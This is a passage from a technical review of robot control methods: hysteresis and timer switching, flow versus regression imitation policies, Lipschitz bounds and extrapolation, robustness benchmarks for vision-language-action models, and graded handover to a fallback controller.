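Much of the work on larger problems has used hand-designed rules. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas) describes a controller that guides a point-sized vehicle past any number of separate ellipsoidal obstacles, in two or more dimensions. The vehicle heads straight for its target until it enters a helmet-shaped zone on the side of an obstacle where the straight path would lead to a collision. The controller then selects one of two points beyond the obstacle and steers the vehicle around the obstacle towards it, at a constant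 scaled distance from the surface. The vehicle returns to the direct route only after it leaves a slightly larger zone, which provides the hysteresis.

This controller stores only the current obstacle and the current mode. Ten obstacles in a row allow 1,024 sequences of left and right choices, but the vehicle doesn't have to store a whole sequence if it chooses a side as it reaches each obstacle. *Hybrid Feedback Control for Global Navigation with Locally Optimal Obstacle Avoidance* (Cheniouni, Berkane and Tayebi, 2024) uses switching to guarantee safe navigation from every start among spherical obstacles in any number of dimensions. These guarantees assume that the controller knows the obstacles' shapes, which a policy working from camera images would first have to estimate.

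Learned versions of hysteresis switching have advanced more slowly. *MultiHyRL* (de Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to vehicles moving among several obstacles and is intended to withstand deliberate attacks on the observations.

Another approach replaces the overlap with a timer. A controller with several learned policies can run the one with the highest estimated value. In *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, de Priester and Sanfelice (2025) point out that small measurement errors can make such a controller chatter, and they enforce a minimum time between switches. In the obstacle example, the vehicle would move 0.2 m sideways during a minimum time of 0.2 seconds, so errors below 0.1 m could not hold it at the centre line. A timer does not require a map of the critical points, but it also delays urgent switches.

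### Do generative robot policies succeed by representing alternatives?

Robots that learn from human demonstrations face the same choice. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to minimise squared error learns to average the two and drives into the obstacle. A generative policy learns a distribution of actions and draws one from it. In a flow-based policy, for example, a network starts from random numbers and refines them into an action over several steps, so different random numbers can lead to different choices. Many researchers thought this ability to represent several distinct actions explained why generative policies had done so well in robotics.

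*Much Ado About Noising* (December 2025) challenges that explanation. It compared flow-based policies with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a few tasks, most of which required high precision. Regression did about as well on Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side.

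The researchers looked for separate alternatives in the flow policies' outputs. They drew many actions for the same observation in deliberately ambiguous situations, such as a robot on the T's axis of symmetry, and found a single cluster each time. They also replaced the random draw with the average of 64 draws, which would work very badly if half the draws went left and half went right. The success rate fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on a set of kitchen tasks, and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task.

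A further test removed the variation between demonstrations by generating new ones with a deterministic policy. With the human demonstrations, flow policies succeeded 78% of the time and regression policies 58%. With the deterministic ones, the rates were 72% and 64%. The researchers emphasise that flow policies kept an advantage, so alternatives in the data can't explain all of it. But the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so variation in the human data may account for more than half of the original gap. That variation need not consist of separate alternatives, since demonstrators also pause for different lengths of time and move with different precision.

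The proposed explanation for the single clusters is that demonstrations are sparse. An observation may consist of dozens of numbers or a whole image, so two demonstrators rarely do different things in nearly the same situation. A network can then fit both demonstrations by changing its action steeply somewhere between the two situations. The researchers obtained the Lipschitz constants mentioned earlier by disturbing the robot's actions slightly to reach nearby, physically possible states and measuring how much each policy's output changed. The table gives averages over 100 states.

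| Task and input | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, state | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Push-T, images | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen, state | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool-hanging, state | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Tool-hanging, images | 1.65 | 1.37 |

The regression policies were steeper in every row, so the flow policies did not succeed by switching more sharply between actions. In the kitchen, where the demonstrators completed the subtasks in different orders, both kinds of policy also produced a similar variety of orders over 1,000 runs.

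The researchers attribute the advantage to refining an action in several steps and adding noise to the intermediate steps during training. A policy with just two refinement steps and no randomness when run roughly matched the flow policies. Adding only the noise or only the extra step did not help.

These results cover flow-based policies that copy demonstrations, and do not establish how often separate alternatives appear when one policy learns many tasks. If the single clusters result from sparse data, alternatives should become more common as datasets grow and more demonstrators act differently in nearly the same situation. Drawing from a distribution would then not be enough, because a policy that drew "left" or "right" afresh at every step could reverse as often as the random choice rule in the previous section. Executing several actions from each draw would hold the choice for a while,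 as a timer does, but the next draw could still reverse it unless the policy remembered which side it had chosen.

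## Inputs unlike the training data

Smoothness helps to very different degrees with larger noise, changed dynamics and new kinds of input. Suppose an engineer trains a steering policy on dry roads with a position sensor that errs by 5 cm. The noise grows if the sensor wears out and errs by 15 cm. The dynamics change if the road ices over, because the same steering command then turns the car less, although every reading looks normal. A fallen tree in the camera image is a new kind of input if no training image contained one.

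### What a Lipschitz bound gives away from the data

Let x be a new input, xᵢ the nearest training input and d the distance between them. If the policy μ has Lipschitz constant L on a region that contains the line between the two, then

$$\|\mu(x)-\mu(x_i)\|\le L\,d.$$

With L = 5 per metre and d = 0.3 m, the action can differ from the one at the training input by up to 1.5. Steering commands run from −1 to 1. If the policy outputs 0 at the training input, the bound allows every command. If it outputs 1 there, the bound excludes only commands below −0.5, and when d is 0.4 m or more, the bound allows every command in this case too.

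A tighter bound would limit the change further, but it wouldn't make the action correct. Suppose the training positions end 0.5 m right of the centre line, where the policy correctly steers left with 0.9. Beyond that point its output falls by 2 per metre. It reaches zero at 0.95 m and −1 at 1.45 m, where the policy steers fully right and drives the car off the road. The policy's Lipschitz constant is only 2 per metre, the same as the gentle sloped rule's.

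A guarantee of correctness needs an assumption about the task. If the correct action a* has Lipschitz constant L* and the policy errs by e at the nearest training input, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\mu(x)-a^*(x)\|\le e+(L+L^*)\,d.$$

Smoothing reduces L, but L* belongs to the task, and it is infinite wherever the correct action jumps.

### How networks extrapolate

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction. Each ReLU unit switches on or off at most once along the way, so the output is a straight line after the last switch.

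A network's behavior outside its training range depends on its activation function. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) fits networks to x² between −3 and 3 and then tests them outside that range. A ReLU network continues with a slope of about 6, so at x = 6 it gives roughly 27 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levels off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A single unit of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in large models, grows on one side and goes flat on the other. However, 14 of 15 trained GELU networks grew without limit on both sides, because they contained some units that grow as x increases and others that grow as x decreases.

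A controller usually caps its output at the motor's limits, so an output that keeps growing ends at full force in one direction. The trend at the edge of the training data determines whether that direction is correct. Steering fully back towards the lane is sensible for a car far to the right, but in the example above the same mechanism takes the car off the road.

Layer normalisation, a common network component, prevents this growth. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by 100 does not change the result. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded for every input, while comparable networks without one can produce arbitrarily large outputs. In tests with two layers of 128 units, the outputs of ordinary networks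 continued the local trend, while those of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data perfectly and still have unbounded outputs, so the guarantee depends on how training chooses the weights. The guarantee adds less for a controller whose commands already have limits. The command may stay near its value at the edge of the training data instead of reaching a limit, but that value can also be wrong.

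In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets with inputs that differed increasingly from the training data. The outputs tended to drift towards a constant close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. Under a squared-error loss, that best answer is the average training label.

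Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. Trained weight matrices respond mainly to the few directions found in training images, so unfamiliar images produced weaker signals. The constants b in each layer then dominated the output, and their combined effect was close to the best constant answer.

Adversarial images were an exception, producing stronger signals and moving the output away from the constant. A model that estimated people's ages was a partial exception. Its estimates drifted towards the average when the photographs were blurred, but rose as isolated noisy pixels were added. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

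These findings don't contradict the straight-line theorem, which applies when an input is scaled up without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, and blur or rotation changes an image's pattern more than the overall magnitude of its pixel values. The theorem is probably the better guide for a policy that reads joint speeds, and the experiments of Kang and colleagues for one that reads camera images.

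If a steering policy that copies demonstrations drifts towards its average action on an unfamiliar road, it will steer almost straight ahead. This is fine on a straight road but wrong in a bend. The error is also harder for a monitoring program to detect than steering at full lock, because the command looks ordinary.

Linear controllers can also fail to respond to some unfamiliar inputs at all. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) proves that a controller trained by policy gradient from zero weights gives zero control in any state direction at right angles to all the states visited in training. This happens because each training step changes the weights only along the visited states. If a controller were trained only on a flat test track, its weight on road tilt would stay at zero, and it would ignore real tilt as well as noise in the tilt sensor.

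A fuzzy controller without shoulders behaves more abruptly, because its last rule keeps its full effect up to the edge of the outermost set, beyond which the output is undefined. Teodorescu shows that if two sets fade out at the same edge, the output there approaches that of the set that fades more slowly. For example, with memberships x and x² and outputs 1 and 3, the output approaches 1 as x goes to zero.

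### Measuring distance between images

The distance d in the Lipschitz bound is a poor measure of how novel a camera image is. If the sun comes out and brightens every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 0.1, the image moves a Euclidean distance of 8.4. A small obstacle that changes a 5-by-5 patch of pixels by 0.5 moves the image only 2.5, less than a third as far.

The choice of coordinates matters for simpler inputs too. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) considers a network trained on sin x between −π and π. If the network receives (sin x, cos x) instead of x, every larger x maps to a point on the circle that the training data already covered, so the network only has to interpolate. The same change makes angles of 370 and 10 degrees identical. This is correct for a car's heading, but it would hide a real difference for a robot joint whose cable has wound round an extra turn.

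A learned network can hide differences in the same way. If ignoring an area beside the road did no harm in training, the network may map a road with a fallen tree and an empty road to nearly the same features. Distance-preserving features are an attempt to prevent this. The designer requires the feature map φ to satisfy

$$c_1\|x-x'\|\le\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|\le c_2\|x-x'\|$$

for positive constants c₁ and c₂. The upper limit is an ordinary Lipschitz bound. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, so that distance from the training data remains visible in the features.

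A network can meet both limits if its layers have the form x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. Each layer multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.1 and ten layers, the total factor lies between 0.35 and 2.6.

The features preserve whatever distance the designer chooses, so if that is pixel distance, sunlight still affects them more than the obstacle does. No map can satisfy both limits while compressing 7,056 independent pixel values into 100 features. If the designer compresses the image first, that step may discard whatever is new in the input.

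*XQCfD* (2026) uses a related idea, stationary features, for which the similarity of two inputs depends only on the difference between them. Away from the training data, the policy returns to a default in which all actions are about equally likely. This suits *XQCfD*'s purpose, exploration during reinforcement learning, but random actions would be a poor default on a working machine. *XQCfD* computes these features from the output of an ordinary network, so the return to the default depends on how smooth that network's features are.

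### Larger noise than in training

Penalised policies kept more of their return than unpenalised ones in the noise tests described earlier. Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026) tested much larger errors in *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*. They trained a simulated robot arm to insert a fragile peg into an 8 mm hole, with about 0.5 mm of clearance. In training, the estimate of the hole's position had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm. In the tests, the errors were uniformly distributed up to 7.5 mm either way, so a third of them exceeded 5 mm, a size that practically never occurred in training.

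Brown and colleagues compared policies that command only positions, policies that also set the arm's stiffness, and hybrid policies that choose whether to control position or force in each direction. All succeeded at least 95% of the time under the training noise. With errors of up to 7.5 mm, the hybrid policies succeeded in nearly 40% of simulated attempts, about ten percentage points more than the position-only policies. On a real arm, the best hybrid policy succeeded in 68% of attempts and the best position-only policy in 33%. The policies that set stiffness did about as well as the hybrid ones but made the real arm press harder.

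The position-only policies searched jerkily and kept losing contact, while the hybrid ones pressed steadily and slid the peg around until it found the hole. This doesn't show that smoothness helped, because Brown and colleagues varied what the policy could command, not how steeply it reacted. If the estimate of the hole's position is 7 mm off, a smoother response to it still takes the peg to the wrong place, but the contact force provides information that the estimate lacks.

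Training with more noise was not an easy solution either. When Brown and colleagues trained position-only policies using noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 mm, some became overcautious and performed poorly.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CMR*, did vary a form of smoothness. Their method trains an encoder φ that turns a humanoid robot's observations into features, which the policy receives as an additional input. For two trajectories s and s′, a penalty acts whenever the distance between their features fails to shrink by a factor κ per step:

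$$L=\mathbb E\Big[\max\big(0,\ \|\varphi(s_{t+1})-\varphi(s'_{t+1})\|^2-\kappa^2\|\varphi(s_t)-\varphi(s'_t)\|^2\big)\Big].$$

An encoder that gave every state the same features would satisfy this perfectly, so a second loss pushes the features of different states apart.

Zeng and colleagues tested the policies on a simulated Unitree G1 crossing uneven ground. They compared CMR with plain PPO, the gradient penalty LCP, and HIM, an earlier method that learns features without the contraction penalty. During training, only the map of ground heights had noise. The table gives the average distance travelled.

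| Test | PPO | HIM | LCP | CMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height-map noise at twice the training level | 0.1 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Slight noise in the height map and body sensors | 0.2 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| The same slight noise, with unfamiliar speed commands | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

The two methods that limit sensitivity did much better than the other two. In the last test, CMR's action rate was slightly higher than LCP's (5.9 against 5.6), so its advantage there did not come from smaller action changes. Zeng and colleagues found that a stronger contraction penalty made movement smoother and more efficient but could make it less responsive.

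The plain PPO policy barely moved even with slight noise. Zeng and colleagues don't report distances without noise, so the table can't show how much of each difference the noise caused.

In their theory, contraction can greatly reduce one factor in the bound on the lost return. In an ordinary system, this factor is L_f^H, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and H is the number of steps. With L_f = 1.1 and H = 100, it is about 14,000. Under contraction, it is 1/(1 − κ), or about 1.1 for the κ of 0.1 they used. But the bound for contraction assumes that the policy's actions are close to the best ones on average and that the reward depends smoothly on the features. The second assumption could fail if the features left out the robot's lean, because they could then contract while the robot fell over.

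### Changed dynamics and terrain

When the dynamics change, the observation may be identical to one from training. The distance d is then zero, and the Lipschitz bound implies only that the policy will output the same action as it did in training.

Smoothness can help or harm here, as the unstable system from earlier shows. If the motors deliver only a fraction b of the commanded force, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − bk, so the system is stable only if bk is between 0.2 and 2.2.

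| Gain k | Loss of motor strength before instability | Stable with readings two steps late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 5% | Yes |
| 0.30 | 33% | Yes |
| 0.37 | 46% | Yes |
| 1.2 | 83% | No |

A low-gain controller can handle delay but not weak motors, and the reverse is true of a high-gain controller. An engineer who doesn't know which change to expect therefore can't choose the safer gain from smoothness alone.

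Experiments on learned controllers provide little evidence about this trade-off. Zeng and colleagues moved their policies from one physics simulator to another without retraining, with noise in the height map. CMR's average error in following commands was 2.36, against 2.51 for HIM, a difference well within the spread of the results. CMR also used about 30% less joint power. Zeng and colleagues did not vary the contraction penalty in this test or include LCP, and they reported only simulation results.

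*DAMP* gives stronger evidence of robustness but none about smoothness. Its policy took a real humanoid over stairs, slopes and cobblestones. Training in simulation varied the robot's mass by up to 5 kg either way (the real one weighs 33 kg), its motor strength by 20%, and the ground friction between 0.1 and 2.0. The training data therefore already covered much of the change in dynamics. Removing the loss that trains the network to estimate hidden quantities, such as friction and terrain height, cut the average stair level reached from 5.76 to 3.38. Removing the imitation of human-like motion cut it to 4.74. Every version of *DAMP* kept the gradient penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

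### New scenes and cameras

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests them by altering seven features of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, and image noise.

A model that tolerates noisy images may still fail when the viewpoint changes. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the w²VLA model succeeded in 88.1% of tasks with noisy images, the best result in the comparison, but in only 9.8% after the camera moved.

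| Change | Loss in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Image noise | 0.5 |
| Background | 1.1 |
| Lighting | 1.6 |
| Camera position | 78.8 |

After a camera is moved, its images can still be clear, but each object appears in a different place. If the camera turns by 5 degrees, an object a metre away appears to have moved about 9 cm. A policy that relies on the old camera position then reaches smoothly for the wrong spot.

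Other models have the same weakness to varying degrees. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compares six models and reports that changing the camera or the robot reduced success the most, to averages of 58% and 60% respectively. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which did best on the unaltered tasks, fell to 40% when the camera changed.

*ΔWAM* (2026) comes closest to testing sensitivity. Its training gives more weight to errors in directions that affect the actions. It succeeded in 87.8% of *LIBERO-Plus* tasks overall and in 96.2% with new starting poses, 6.5 points more than the best competitor. According to the study, this weighting helps with some changes to the robot and the observations but doesn't by itself solve viewpoint shifts. The models it compares differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sensitivity.

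Some faults in a robot's hardware do not change its camera images. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps the tasks fixed and alters eleven properties of the equipment, such as the camera mounting, the control rate and how strongly the robot responds to commands. Across nine models, training on altered images did not help with faults that leave the images unchanged. *RobustVLA* (2025) extends the training data to cover several anticipated kinds of disturbance, and reports better robustness on a real arm under changed lighting, miscalibrated motors and noisy images. None of these benchmarks varies smoothness on its own.

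### Graded handover to a fallback

If the learned controller can't be trusted on unfamiliar inputs, a simple fallback controller can take over. Let n(o) be a novelty score for the observation o, such as the distance to the nearest training example in feature space. The combined action is

$$a=(1-w)\,\mu(o)+w\,a_{\text{safe}}(o), \qquad w=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{n(o)-n_1}{n_2-n_1},\,0,\,1\right).$$

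Below n₁ the learned policy μ has full control, above n₂ the fallback does, and in between the weight changes gradually.

Blending the two controllers' commands has the same advantage over an abrupt switch as a slope has over a threshold. Suppose the learned policy commands a throttle of 0.6 and the fallback commands gentle braking at −0.2. The true score is 0.5, and each measurement of it has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A switch at 0.5 changes controllers on half the steps on average, so the command changes by an average of 0.4 per step. With a ramp from 0.3 to 0.7, the average change is 0.11. At a true score of 0.4, however, the ramp still produces an average change of about 0.11, while the switch produces only 0.04.

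The Lipschitz constant of the combined controller is at most

$$\max(L_\mu,L_{\text{safe}})+\frac{D\,L_n}{n_2-n_1},$$

where D is the largest difference between the two actions and L_n is the Lipschitz constant of the score. A wider ramp is gentler, but it either gives the fallback influence over more familiar inputs or leaves the learned policy some control over stranger ones.

A fuzzy controller can do this with one extra rule, a fallback with output z₀ and a constant strength c, which takes over as the other rules fade:

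$$u=\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i+c\,z_0}{\sum_i w_i+c}.$$

With c = 0.1, the fallback's share is 9% when the other rules' strengths add up to 1, 50% when they add up to 0.1, and 100% when no other rule fires.

Kang and colleagues obtained a similar effect without a separate score. Their network predicted the reward for assigning each of ten labels to an image or for abstaining. A correct label earned 1, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. In training, the average reward for any given label was −3.5. Noisier images pushed the predictions towards these averages, so the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier trained without examples of abstaining almost never abstained. A controller's value network might similarly choose a "stop" action if stopping had the best average value. But Kang and colleagues tested only single decisions, and their method relies on predictions drifting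 towards the average, which did not happen in the age-estimation example.

### When the score is wrong or the actions don't mix

If the network maps a fallen tree to the features of an empty road, the score is close to zero and the learned policy keeps full control. Contraction makes this more likely because it moves different inputs closer together, so computing the score before contraction is safer. The opposite error, a high score for harmless sunlight, makes the car brake unnecessarily.

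A score based on images also misses the hardware faults in *LIBERO-RIG* that leave the picture unchanged. Comparing the robot's predicted movement with its actual movement would detect some of them, but only after the robot has started to move wrongly.

The fallback has to be safe. Cutting power may be safe for an arm at rest but not for a balancing robot. In the unstable system, suppose the learned gain is 0.37 and the fallback does nothing. If the fallback's share of the control is w, the combined gain is 0.37(1 − w), which drops below the stabilising minimum of 0.2 once w exceeds 46%.

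Blending also fails when the two controllers make incompatible choices, such as passing an obstacle on opposite sides. The commands can conflict within a single joint or direction too. For each choice between position and force, Brown and colleagues select one instead of blending them, because a weighted mixture can contain contradictory commands, such as to move down and to reduce the downward force.

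Two controllers that each work alone can fail when mixed. Suppose a machine has two deviations, x and y, and a controller can set their next values directly. One controller changes (x, y) to (4y, 0), and the other changes it to (0, 4x). Either one, used alone, brings both deviations to zero in two steps. An equal mixture gives (2y, 2x), which doubles the total deviation at every step. Alternating between the controllers makes the remaining deviation grow by a factor of four per step. Running either controller for two steps in a row avoids both failures.
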